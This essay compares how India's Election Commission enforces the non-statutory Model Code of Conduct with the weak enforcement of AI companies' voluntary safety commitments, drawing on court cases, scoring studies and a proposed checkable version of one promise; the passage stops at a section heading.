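# India's Model Code of Conduct and the enforcement of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

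## What the Indian election code and the AI safety commitments are

The Model Code of Conduct is a set of campaign rules for India's political parties and candidates. No legislature has enacted it. The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, puts the code into force on the day it announces an election and lifts it when the election is over. For the 2019 general election, the code was in force for about ten and a half weeks, from the announcement on 10 March to the count on 23 May. During that time, a minister who announced a new grant or laid the foundation stone of a bridge was in breach of it.

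Companies that build the most capable AI systems have also taken on written rules that no statute backs. Since 2023 they have made safety promises to the White House, to governments at international summits, and in their own policy documents. Very little published work compares these promises with the Indian code, so most parallels between the two are inferred from separate records. The Indian record is far longer, because parties there have had some version of a code since 1960.

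### Who runs Indian elections

India elects a national Parliament, whose lower house (the Lok Sabha) has 543 constituencies, and a legislature in each state. Article 324 of the Constitution gives a single body, the Election Commission, the "superintendence, direction and control" of the electoral rolls and of the conduct of elections to Parliament, the state legislatures, and the offices of President and Vice-President.

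The rest of the article covers the commissioners' appointment, job security and staff. The President, who acts on the government's advice, appoints the Chief Election Commissioner and any other commissioners, subject to whatever law Parliament passes on the matter. The President can remove the chief only by the procedure and on the grounds that apply to a Supreme Court judge, and nobody may worsen the chief's terms of service after the appointment. The other commissioners are less protected, since the President can remove them on the chief's recommendation. When the Election Commission requests staff, the President or the governor of a state must supply them, so a small body in New Delhi can call on the state's officials for the length of an election.

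Article 324 does not mention the conduct of parties, a code, or penalties. The Election Commission's authority to apply the Model Code rests on a broad reading of "superintendence, direction and control", which the courts have supported. Parliament of India's *Electoral Reforms* (2013), a standing committee report, notes that the Supreme Court's judgment in *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1978) and two later judgments recognised a residual power in the Commission to act where the enacted laws are silent or insufficient. In a 2013 case about campaign giveaways, the Supreme Court went further and called Article 324 the "fountainhead" of the powers behind the Commission's instructions under the Model Code. The committee added that the Commission may not use the article to acquire legislative power. Indian lawyers have not fully settled how far an unelected body can go in filling gaps before it is making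 law.

The committee also recorded that the Election Commission sees itself as an umpire who shows a yellow card when someone commits a foul, after which the game restarts.

### What the Model Code covers

The code has eight parts and fills six pages of the Election Commission of India's *Compendium of Instructions on Model Code of Conduct* (2024). About two hundred pages of letters and instructions follow, most of them on how officials should apply the code.

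Part I, on general conduct, forbids parties and candidates from aggravating tension between castes, religions or language groups, appealing to caste or communal feeling for votes, and campaigning in temples, mosques or churches. They must confine criticism of rivals to policies, programme and past record, and may not criticise aspects of private life unconnected with public activities. Parts II and III cover meetings and processions. Organisers must tell the police the time and route, keep processions to the right of the road, and not burn effigies of opponents. Parts IV to VI cover polling day, the polling booth and the observers the Election Commission sends to receive complaints. Parties may not hand out liquor on polling day or in the 48 hours before it, and the identity slips they give voters must be plain white paper with no symbol or name.

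Part VII covers the party in power, meaning the party that governs the country or a state during the election. This party has advantages no rival can match because it controls officials, aircraft, the government's advertising budget and public money. Under Part VII, ministers may not combine official visits with campaigning, or use official vehicles and staff to campaign. The governing party must let its rivals use public grounds and helipads on the same terms as itself, and it may not use public money to buy newspaper advertisements about its achievements. From the day the Election Commission announces the election, ministers may not announce grants, promise roads or drinking water, lay foundation stones, or make ad hoc appointments that could sway voters.

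Part VIII covers election manifestos. Parties should explain the reasoning behind their promises and broadly indicate how they would pay for them. They should also avoid promises likely to "vitiate the purity of the election process". These provisions are much softer than Part VII, and it is hard to say what would breach them.

Officials take Part VII seriously enough to ask permission for things it does not cover. In March 2014 the Ministry of Defence asked the Election Commission for clearance to make a routine purchase of 6,400 tonnes of edible oil for the troops. The Commission replied that the code does not apply to matters directly concerning the defence forces and made this a standing instruction. Five years earlier it had complained to the chief electoral officers of the states, who run elections there on its behalf, that they were forwarding so many queries of this kind that its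 staff had no time for other important work. These letters show that the civil service treats the code as binding, but not whether ministers obey it when doing so would lose them votes.

Much of the code also repeats the law. According to the Parliament of India committee, most of the provisions in Parts I to IV correspond to provisions of the Indian Penal Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure or the Representation of the People Act 1951, the main election statute. A candidate who bribes a voter, for example, breaks the Model Code and commits a crime. The committee therefore thought it "erroneous" to describe the code as voluntary. That judgement fits the rules on bribery and hate speech better than the rules on grants and foundation stones, which the committee did not include in the same statement. The rules on grants and foundation stones restrict the most powerful party most but have the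 least statute behind them, and without the code a minister would be free to announce grants and lay foundation stones.

The Election Commission can warn or censure a party or candidate for any breach. It can also suspend or withdraw a party's recognition as a national or state party under paragraph 16A, which it added to its own order on election symbols in 1994.

### How the code grew

The code began as a local experiment, and the Election Commission took it over by stages.

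| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | The administration in Kerala, a southern state, tries out a code of conduct for parties at the state election |
| 1962 | The Election Commission circulates the code to all recognised parties and urges state governments to win the parties' consent |
| 26 September 1968 | The Election Commission issues a "Minimum Code of Conduct" under the Chief Election Commissioner's signature |
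| 1979 and 1982 | The Election Commission revises the code |
| 1991 | The Election Commission consolidates the code and begins to insist on strict compliance |
| 5 July 2013 | The Supreme Court directs the Election Commission to write guidelines on manifestos |
| 19 February 2014 | The Election Commission issues the final manifesto guidelines, now Part VIII |
| March 2019 | The Election Commission adds limits on when parties may release manifestos |

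Accounts disagree about when the code became comprehensive. An explainer in The Hindu dates the comprehensive code to October 1979. The parliamentary committee's account goes from 1962 straight to 1991, when it says the Election Commission consolidated the code. The Commission's own history, *Leap of Faith*, dates an earlier code to 1968 and lists revisions in 1979, 1982, 1991 and 2013. So a fuller text existed from 1979, and the 1991 version revised it. The 1991 changes were mostly to enforcement, which is why people who care about enforcement treat that year as the code's real beginning.

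The date of the last revision is similarly unclear. The Commission's history puts it in 2013, the year of the Supreme Court's judgment, but the committee's August 2013 report still describes a code of seven parts, and the Commission's final letter on manifestos dates from February 2014.

An administration drafted the first version of the code, the Election Commission circulated it and kept rewriting it, and the parties consented. Parliament passed no legislation at any of these steps. Politicians often describe the code as rules the parties wrote for themselves, which leaves out the roles of the administration and the Commission. According to the committee, the parties generally accepted and followed the code in 1962, but it gave no figures, and the Commission had little means of punishing a party that did not comply in those years.

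### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the first major set of AI commitments, eight promises that the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia, Adobe and Palantir, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

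Two of the eight promises concern testing and warning. Companies would red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and models' ability to copy themselves. They would also share information about risks with each other and with governments. Two more promises concern security. Companies would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four concern trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on social risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

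These promises vary a lot in how firmly they bind companies. A company either runs a bounty programme for flaws or it doesn't, but almost any company with a trust and safety team could claim to meet a commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. A company some way behind the leaders could have kept releasing models for years without those commitments applying. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

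The White House commitments include no penalty for companies that break them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a basic flaw in the government's failure to create any way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The paper scored the sixteen signatories on public evidence and found an average of 53 per cent. The Biden administration, which collected the commitments, has since left office and its executive order on AI has been rescinded, but the commitments were never formally undone.

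Sixteen companies signed the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) overlaps with the White House list but adds Zhipu.ai in China, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI in France, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

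The Seoul text is more demanding than the White House one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which each company agrees to assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to state in advance which safeguards would keep the risk under the threshold and what it will do if a model crosses it. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause commitment is the clause closest in kind to Part VII of the Model Code, because keeping it would require a powerful signatory to give up something it badly wants.

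Each company sets its own thresholds, though, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The accountability section commits companies to internal governance, with assigned roles and resources. Companies promise transparency to outsiders except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They must explain how outsiders take part in judging their compliance, "if at all". A company may change its approach over time if it publishes its reasons. The commitments again include no penalty and no independent body to judge compliance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them in the British government's announcement but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

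The signatories promised to publish the results of this exercise as a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own account of which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Anthropic says its current thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields, including AI development itself. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards against theft and misuse. Most frameworks work in roughly this way. The company tests a model for a capability, compares the result with a threshold set in advance, and applies the protections attached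 to that threshold.

Twelve companies had published such documents by the time METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework. Four of them were among the original sixteen: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Seoul text sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

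Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee a usable rule either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found the wording often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026, some of which dropped or loosened earlier promises.

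Legal requirements have begun to apply alongside these documents. Since December 2025 Anthropic has kept a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California statute on frontier AI, and for other legal requirements, while describing the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A company can now have two sets of rules on overlapping risks, only one of which a regulator can enforce.

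At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described them as two voluntary undertakings by Indian and global companies, to share data on how people use AI and to improve it in under-represented languages. Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that they make no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on AI risk. They add nothing to the pause commitment made at Seoul, and the government did not visibly draw on India's long experience with the Model Code.

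### The question

No statute enacts India's Model Code of Conduct, but the Election Commission has applied it to governing parties since the early 1990s. Can rules without a statute restrain powerful actors for decades, and if so, how? One possible source of restraint is the Commission's constitutional standing and the officials it borrows. Another is the criminal law behind Parts I to IV, in which case the code is less voluntary than it looks and AI companies have less to learn from it. Rival parties also have strong reasons to report each other, and voters will soon judge them all. AI companies have competitors and customers, but they don't face elections.

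## Writing the rules: what they forbid, when they start and whom they bind

A rule with no statute behind it can restrain people only if somebody can tell when they have broken it. The Model Code bars ministers from laying foundation stones once the Election Commission announces an election. A breach is easy to identify and usually recorded, since ministers lay foundation stones to attract cameras. The code also tells parties and candidates to avoid any activity that may aggravate existing differences between castes and communities. That clause covers far more people and conduct, and fair-minded listeners could disagree about whether a given speech had broken it.

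### Which clauses an outsider can check

The Parliament of India committee's 2013 report prints the code clause by clause and, in a second annexure, lists the statutes then in force alongside it. The right-hand column below follows that annexure. The middle column is a judgement based on the wording of each clause.

| Clause | Can an outsider check it? | Statute in the 2013 annexure |
|---|---|---|
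| No activity that may aggravate differences between communities | Hardly: it turns on the likely effect of words | Election and criminal law on promoting enmity between groups |
| Criticise rivals only on policies, programme, record and work | Hardly: much of a politician's life is arguably "record" | Defamation |
| No use of private land or walls without the owner's permission | Yes | Criminal trespass |
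| Tell the police the time and place of a meeting | Yes | Failure to give a required notice |
| No liquor on polling day or in the 48 hours before | Yes | Liquor offence under the 1951 election act |
| Plain white identity slips for voters | Yes | None |
| No official aircraft, vehicles or staff for campaigning | Yes | None |
| No new grants, promises of roads or foundation stones by ministers | Yes | None |
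| No public advertising meant to help the governing party | Partly: the advertisement is visible, the motive is not | None |
| No ad hoc appointments that may sway voters | Partly: the appointment is visible, the effect is not | None |

The two clauses that are hardest to check are both backed by criminal law, so a court can eventually settle what counts as promoting enmity or as defamation. Most of the clauses in Part VII, on the party in power, describe acts that anyone can observe, but the committee's annexure lists no statute beside any of them. This contradicts what committee members had insisted at a meeting with the government's chief legislative official in May 2013, that every paragraph of the code rested on some statute.

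The blank space in the annexure slightly overstates the gap in the law. The 1951 act lists "corrupt practices" that can cost a winner the seat. These include some misuse of official machinery, but the Election Commission told a court in 1997 that they do not cover all of it. The entries that do appear in the annexure also match the code less closely than they seem to. For processions, it lists little beyond the offence of wrongful restraint, which means blocking somebody's path. Marchers who carry an effigy of a rival down an empty street break the code without committing that offence.

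Part VII opens by requiring the governing party to give no cause for any complaint that it has used its official position for its campaign. This rule would be useless on its own, because somebody in Indian politics will always complain. The list of banned acts that follows makes the rule specific, though it also shows a careful minister what is still allowed. The bans fall mainly on taking credit. Ministers may not lay a foundation stone, but the text exempts civil servants, so a project can begin without a politician on the platform. The list also does not require contractors to stop building a road.

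### The fight over the start date

The effectiveness of a ban on announcing grants depends on when it starts. The Model Code applies from the day the Election Commission announces the election dates, but the legal process starts only when the President or a state's governor issues a formal notification under the 1951 act. The notification usually comes a few weeks after the announcement, and in the winter of 1996–97 the government of Punjab, a northern state, fought over whether the code applied during two of those weeks.

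The term of Punjab's assembly was due to end on 15 March 1997. On 22 December 1996 the governing Congress party announced a package of measures for farmers, traders, women, pensioners, students and others, and promised to start some of them on 1 January. On 30 December the Election Commission announced the election. The same day it told the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, by fax that the Model Code now applied and that the government could not transfer officials with election duties. The governor was not due to issue the notification of the election until 13 January.

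Rajinder Kaur Bhattal, the chief minister, called the Commission a "super administrator". According to Business Standard's *Bhattal Attacks Ec Over Poll Code* (1997), she complained that the Commission was summoning all the files and that her government had come to a standstill. She wanted the code to start at notification.

Harbans Singh Jalal asked the High Court to cancel the fax and make the state carry out the Congress government's package, although he had been an organiser in the farmers' wing of the Shiromani Akali Dal, a rival of Congress. The Union government in New Delhi backed his main legal claim. It argued that nothing in the Constitution or in election law let the Commission enforce the code, that the central and state governments had never been parties to it, and that the Commission's authority over an election began only with the notification. Punjab's government argued much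 the same about the date, but said it had obeyed the Commission anyway.

The Commission answered that starting the code at notification would defeat its purpose. Once the polling date is known, a government has a strong incentive to hand out money, and no rule would forbid it until the notification. The Commission also reported that in 1996 some national parties had asked for the code to start earlier, at least three months before an election, because they feared how governing parties would use that time.

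The Punjab-Haryana High Court ruled in *Harbans Singh Jalal, Ex-Mla vs Union Of India* on 27 May 1997. Punjab had voted in February, so the ruling could no longer change anything there, but both sides still wanted one. The judges faced a difficulty because since 1952 the Supreme Court had treated an "election" as the process from the notification to the declaration of the result.

The judges pointed out that the 1952 judgment had itself quoted an English legal encyclopaedia, according to which an election begins, for some purposes, before its first formal step, once the contest is "reasonably imminent". English law could hold people to account for bribes and spending from months before they formally became candidates. The judges also cited a 1968 case in which India's Supreme Court had called it an "evil practice" to arrange public spending in constituencies on the eve of an election, even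 where this fell short of a corrupt practice. They reasoned that the eve of an election must come before the notification that starts it. Article 324 obliges the Commission to secure a free and fair election, the code contradicts no statute, and the parties had accepted the announcement as the starting point. The judges concluded that the Commission could direct a government to follow the code from the day of the announcement.

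The judges also held the Union government's past conduct against it. In 1969 it had declined to write a rule on ministers' discretionary grants, preferring a convention that ministers would ordinarily make none in the three months before polling. Having made that choice, it was poorly placed to object that the code was only a convention.

The ruling is more persuasive about the code's purpose than about the law. The English examples concern candidates' liability under statutes, which is quite different from a commission's power to instruct a government, and the Commission's own lawyer had conceded that the election process starts only with the notification. The judges relied heavily on consent, but they did not require the Punjab government to have signed anything, because the party that ran it had accepted the code.

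The Union government appealed to the Supreme Court. According to the Parliament of India committee, the Court closed the case by taking note of an agreement between the government and the Election Commission. Under the agreement, the code would apply from the announcement of an election, which the Commission would ordinarily make no more than about three weeks before the notification. A note to Part VII of the code now contains this limit. The start date is thus a compromise, and the word "ordinarily" allows the Commission to announce some elections earlier.

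Accounts differ on how well the limit has held. The committee wrote in one paragraph that the gap was "often" more than three weeks and in another that it "invariably" was. "Invariably" cannot be right for the whole history of the code, since Punjab's gap was fourteen days. The High Court also wrongly described Punjab's gap as more than three weeks. The limit covers only the first part of the time the code is in force. India votes in phases, and the code applies until the Commission has declared the results for all of them, so in 2019 it lasted ten and a half weeks.

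The Commission enforces the code and also decides when it starts, and a minister in office cannot postpone that date. Jalal alleged that the Commission had called the election early to stall the welfare package, which the government had announced only eight days before. The judges rejected this. The law allowed an election at any time in the assembly's last six months, the Commission wanted to finish before the state and national budgets in late February, and it had announced by-elections elsewhere in the same press note.

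### Work that stops and work that moves earlier

State governments and parties repeated Bhattal's complaint to the 2013 committee, saying that development work stops when the code begins. The committee agreed. It wrote that when several states vote together in three or four phases, the code can be in force for more than ninety days and can paralyse development work for five to six months. It recommended starting the code when the election is notified, as Punjab's government had unsuccessfully argued in 1997.

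The committee gave no count of stalled projects, and many of its witnesses were governments that the code restrains. Its own figures also suggest that the text of the code is not the only cause of delay, because they show work stopping for five or six months under a code that lasts three. Officials may also be stopping work that the code allows. One suggestion to the committee was to let work continue where officials had called for bids and awarded the contract before the announcement, and another was not to discontinue ongoing work. Part VII does not forbid either. Civil servants who ask permission to buy cooking oil for the army are likely to pause a road contract too, unless someone has told them in writing that it may go ahead. States also lose senior staff during elections, because the Commission borrows them as observers in other states.

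So the code probably stops more activity than it forbids during the weeks when it applies. It stops nothing at other times, and a large study of rural roads shows how much electoral activity happens then.

*Elections and Rural Road Construction* (Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri, 2024) draws on records of 150,000 roads that 18 states built between 2000 and 2013 under a national scheme to connect villages. The central government approves and pays for the roads, and the states build them. Members of the state assemblies have a formal say when officials draw up the list of roads. They also attend the opening ceremonies, and signboards at both ends of each road carry the scheme's logo.

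Each state elects its assembly every five years, but the states vote in different years, and politicians cannot choose the scheduled date. The economists therefore compared the same constituency across the years of a term, with the first year as the baseline, and allowed for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. They followed each road through approval, contract award and completion.

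Road approvals rise in the fourth year of the term. The paper's introduction gives the increase as two extra roads per constituency, or 40 per cent above the average. The main estimate is 1.6 extra roads on an average of 4.8, or 33 per cent, and it rises to 46 per cent excluding terms that ended in an early election. Completions are 27 per cent above average in the fifth year, when voters go to the polls. A road takes about 1.6 years to build once a contractor has the job, so the timing looks planned.

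The economists found no sign that the rush made the roads worse, later or more expensive per kilometre. It did affect which roads came first. Roads from the last year of a term were planned to take about 19 days less to build than roads from the first year. The pre-election rise was smaller in districts with a lot of barren or rocky land and larger where more people could not read. The literacy result fits the economists' theory that politicians use roads to impress voters who know little else about their competence.

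These findings do not measure the effect of the Model Code. The paper's main text never mentions the code, and the data count roads by financial year, while the code usually lasts for weeks. The fourth-year peak cannot show that politicians rush to approve roads before the code starts, because anyone who wants a road finished by polling day has to approve it more than a year earlier, with or without the code. The study does suggest that a ban on late announcements can remove little of the advantage of holding office. The approvals come long before any start date proposed in Punjab's dispute, including the three months that some parties wanted. When the election is announced, the roads are already under construction, and Part VII does not stop builders from finishing them in view of voters.

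Earlier research is consistent with this. In a 2000 World Bank paper, Khemani found that elections had a large effect on road building by state public works departments and a much smaller one on state finances. In *Election Cycles and Electricity Provision* (2015), Baskaran, Min and Uppal found that state governments manipulate the electricity supply around special elections, even where they have little money to spend. The Model Code also applies during those elections, but the list in Part VII covers grants, promises and appointments and does not mention who gets electricity or for how many hours.

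Isolating the code's effect would need finer data. A study could compare new grants or contracts in the weeks just before and just after an election announcement, using the different dates on which the Commission announces elections in different states. Published work of this kind is hard to find. *Political Cycles in MGNREGS Implementation* (Vinay and Viswanathan, 2020) is probably the nearest. It uses monthly figures for 22 states, from April 2012 to June 2019, on India's rural employment scheme, which guarantees each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In states that regional parties governed, the scheme generated significantly less work near national elections, while demand for work was significantly higher near state elections. The code could have caused the fall in work, but so could officials' absence on election duty, or a regional party's reluctance to run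 a scheme that voters might credit to the party in New Delhi. The paper's explanation leans towards rivalry between the state and the centre. The incentive that the most consequential part of the Model Code is meant to restrain is therefore well documented, and it is plausible that the code restrains it, but there is no good estimate of how much.

Critics in India have noted that the rules cover announcements, but governments can still gain an advantage by timing the delivery of benefits. A 2026 commentary in Outlook India argued that the code's credibility depends on how and when governments deliver benefits as well as on what they announce. A ban on delivery would be much harder to write, because pensions and food rations have to arrive during elections too, and a referee would need to know the normal schedule to say that a government had departed from it.

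### Closing a gap in who is bound

Parts I to IV of the Model Code apply to every party and candidate, and most of Part VII applies to ministers and "other authorities". The code covers the whole country during a national election and only the state concerned during a state election. In a by-election for a single seat, the limits on development work cover only the part of the district that is voting, but the limits on official tours and publicly funded advertising cover the whole district.

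The Commission has also long instructed serving government employees to stay out of campaigns and not to lend their names, position or authority to any side, as IANS's *ECI tightens political neutrality rules for retired officials ahead of 2027 Assembly* (2026) recounts. But state governments also hire retired officials as advisers or in other posts. Though no longer serving employees, they may still have the standing to call a meeting that younger officials feel they must attend.

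The Hitavada's *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026) reports that the Commission had received complaints that retired officials on state payrolls were convening meetings of the officers who run elections. On 9 November 2026 the Commission wrote to the senior civil servants and election chiefs of Uttar Pradesh, Punjab, Uttarakhand, Goa and Manipur, which vote early in 2027. The restrictions on serving employees now also cover retired officials and anyone else whom a state government engages or re-employs. They may not campaign, summon an election officer from a constituency or district where the Commission has announced a poll, or hold meetings or video conferences with such an officer.

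The letter is well drafted. The old instructions covered people according to their employment status, which state governments could get round by rehiring. The new ones also name the act of summoning an election officer, which leaves records such as a meeting notice or a call log. The Commission sent the letter before the campaigns had started and didn't need a legislature to do it. But it acted only after complaints about past elections, and it is too early to know whether anyone will obey.

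### Scoring the White House promises

The AI commitments have no public starting point like the announcement of an election. The July 2023 threshold depended on how powerful a model was, and a company usually knows whether it is training a model above the threshold well before anyone else does. Most of the promises are also worded more like Part I of the Code than Part VII. "Protecting children" and "advancing privacy" are aims that nobody disputes, and it is hard to imagine what would breach them.

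Wang and colleagues tried to check the eight commitments anyway. They broke them into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and scored each of the 16 signatories yes or no on every indicator, making 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, policies and safety frameworks, and ignored leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers scored everything separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

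The two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 per cent, even though both had read the commitments closely and were writing the criteria as they went. The paper gives the wording of the commitments as a core reason for the disagreements, along with the uneven detail in what companies publish.

The companies' scores average 53 per cent but vary widely. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple scored lowest with 13. Apple was also the last to sign, so it had much less time to publish anything. The averages for the eight commitments vary almost as widely.

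| Commitment | Average | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 report what their models can do |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with government |
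| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the text names |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero in the lower count |

The paper gives two figures for the last row, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero in one count and full marks in the other. The same five other companies have partial scores in both counts. The discrepancy is small, but it shows how hard it is to score a promise with no defined scope. Several signatories do little or no model development, so scorers have to decide whether a company with no weights to guard has kept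 a promise to guard them. The same problem inflates the top row. The average on watermarking is 84 per cent among the eight companies that make audio or image models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership itself earned companies points for sharing information, but that could account for at most two of the thirty indicators, and the gap is equivalent to ten. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023, by 69 per cent to 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed anything, and the study has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison.

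The most important limit is that a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company may be guarding its weights very carefully and publishing nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliges companies to publish, and full disclosure of security arrangements could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so others could probably reveal more without harm. A point can also be too generous, because the scorers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

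The evidence stops at the end of 2024, before the release of any model that these companies now sell. The 2025 assessment scored twelve safety frameworks, but it graded companies' written policies and did not repeat the check on the White House promises. Wang and colleagues make modest proposals for the next set of commitments. They suggest that each promise should state what evidence would show that a company had kept it, fit the company's actual role, and come with a public report, perhaps six months after signing.

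### One promise rewritten as a test

The promise "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" is one of the vaguer ones. To score it, Wang and colleagues had to write their own criterion, which required a company to identify such a team and to indicate in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This is a large improvement, although scorers must still judge what counts as "adequate". Google and Inflection passed because they showed that safety checks were part of their pre-launch process and that their teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

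The Indian clauses that work best specify a triggering event, a period, the people they cover and an act that leaves evidence. The right-hand column below applies this pattern to the promise. Its wording is illustrative, and the numbers of days and months are arbitrary.

| Element | White House wording | Wang and colleagues' criterion | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | None | Anyone outside the team that built a new model, staff or customer, is about to get access to it |
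| Date | None | Documents up to 31 December 2024 | The head of trust and safety approves or refuses in writing before access begins, and the company publishes the decision within 30 days |
| Scope | "Companies" | A team that the company identifies | Every model that beats the company's previous best on tests it has named in advance, and any model at all if a year has passed since the last decision |
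| Evidence | None | Signs of adequate resources or of authority | The signed and dated decision, the size of the team, and the number of releases it delayed or refused in the past twelve months |

The event that triggers the rule matters most. A rule that began at public release would be easier to observe, but it would leave out the weeks or months in which a company's own staff use the model, much as starting India's code at notification would have left out the weeks in which Punjab wanted to spend. If the rule began with internal use, only the company would see it start. In India the Election Commission announces the election, which starts the code, and a minister cannot hide or delay the announcement. An AI company sets its own release dates and keeps its own access logs, so the trigger would need a record that someone outside the company could later inspect.

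The clause about a year without a decision is meant to stop a company that dislikes the rule from avoiding it with a series of small upgrades, none of which beats the previous best by enough to count. The road study makes this tactic easy to predict. Similarly, the trigger covers access by anyone outside the team that built the model, whatever their job title, so a company could not avoid it by giving the model to contractors first, as state governments could once avoid the rules on serving officials by hiring retired ones.

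Under this version, the company breaks its promise if it has not published a decision within 30 days after access begins. A researcher can identify the breach without knowing whether the company follows good practice internally. The company can leave technical details of the model's weaknesses out of the published decision, because it has to show only that the team made a decision, when it did so, and what it decided.

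The test still misses a good deal. A head of trust and safety who wants to keep the job can approve everything on time, and a company can report a large team that nobody listens to. The count of delayed and refused releases is meant to catch this, but a count of zero could come from either a powerless team or engineers who fix problems before they ask for approval. The wording would also suit large developers better than small ones, where the person who approves a release may be the person who built the model. A company that trains no models would fall outside the scope and receive no score, so nobody would have to choose between zero and full marks, as the scorers did with Palantir.

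## Choosing a referee and giving it power

Even a rule that outsiders can check needs a referee who is willing to call breaches and is hard to ignore. India had no such referee for most of the Model Code's first thirty years. According to the Centre for Public Impact's case study *India's electoral reform* (2016), parties largely ignored the code between 1962 and 1990, mainly because it lacked legal force. By 2010 it was shaping how they campaigned.

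Lack of legal force cannot fully explain why ministers disregarded the code in the 1980s, because ministers feared it in the 1990s even though Parliament did not enact it in 1991. A government committee had proposed in 1990 that the more important clauses become law, but they did not. The rules were much the same in both decades. The Election Commission had changed its behaviour, relying mostly on powers it already had.

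### A power for whatever the law leaves out

The most important of those powers came from a dispute over a vote count. Deccan Chronicle's *Codes & conduct* (2015), an article by a senior Supreme Court advocate, describes the case. A parliamentary constituency in Punjab voted on 16 March 1977. Counting went peacefully in five of its segments on 20 March, but violence stopped the count in the others the next day. The Commission cancelled the poll in the whole constituency and ordered a new one. Mohinder Singh Gill, one of the candidates, would have accepted a recount but went to court to stop a second vote.

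The election statute provided for fresh voting at particular polling stations but did not mention cancelling the vote across a constituency. Five Supreme Court judges upheld the Commission anyway in December 1977 (lawyers usually cite the judgment as 1978, the year it was published). Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer wrote that legislators could not foresee everything, and that Article 324 "operates in areas left unoccupied by legislation".

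The judges also held that the Commission may not defy a valid statute and must act fairly, without bad faith or partiality. Krishna Iyer answered the objection that the Commission's power would make it a "constitutional despot" by saying that a court could quash any misuse. But court rulings often come late. In the Punjab dispute over welfare spending, the High Court ruled three months after the state had voted.

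*Mohinder Singh Gill* matters to the Model Code, though the case was not about it, because Part VII, which has little statute behind it, is in the area where the judgment lets the Commission act. Courts made that connection only later, and the Commission made little use of its best legal argument for thirteen years. Krishna Iyer had allowed for this, writing that the fate of democracy depended on the man as much as on the constitutional text.

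### Seshan's confrontations

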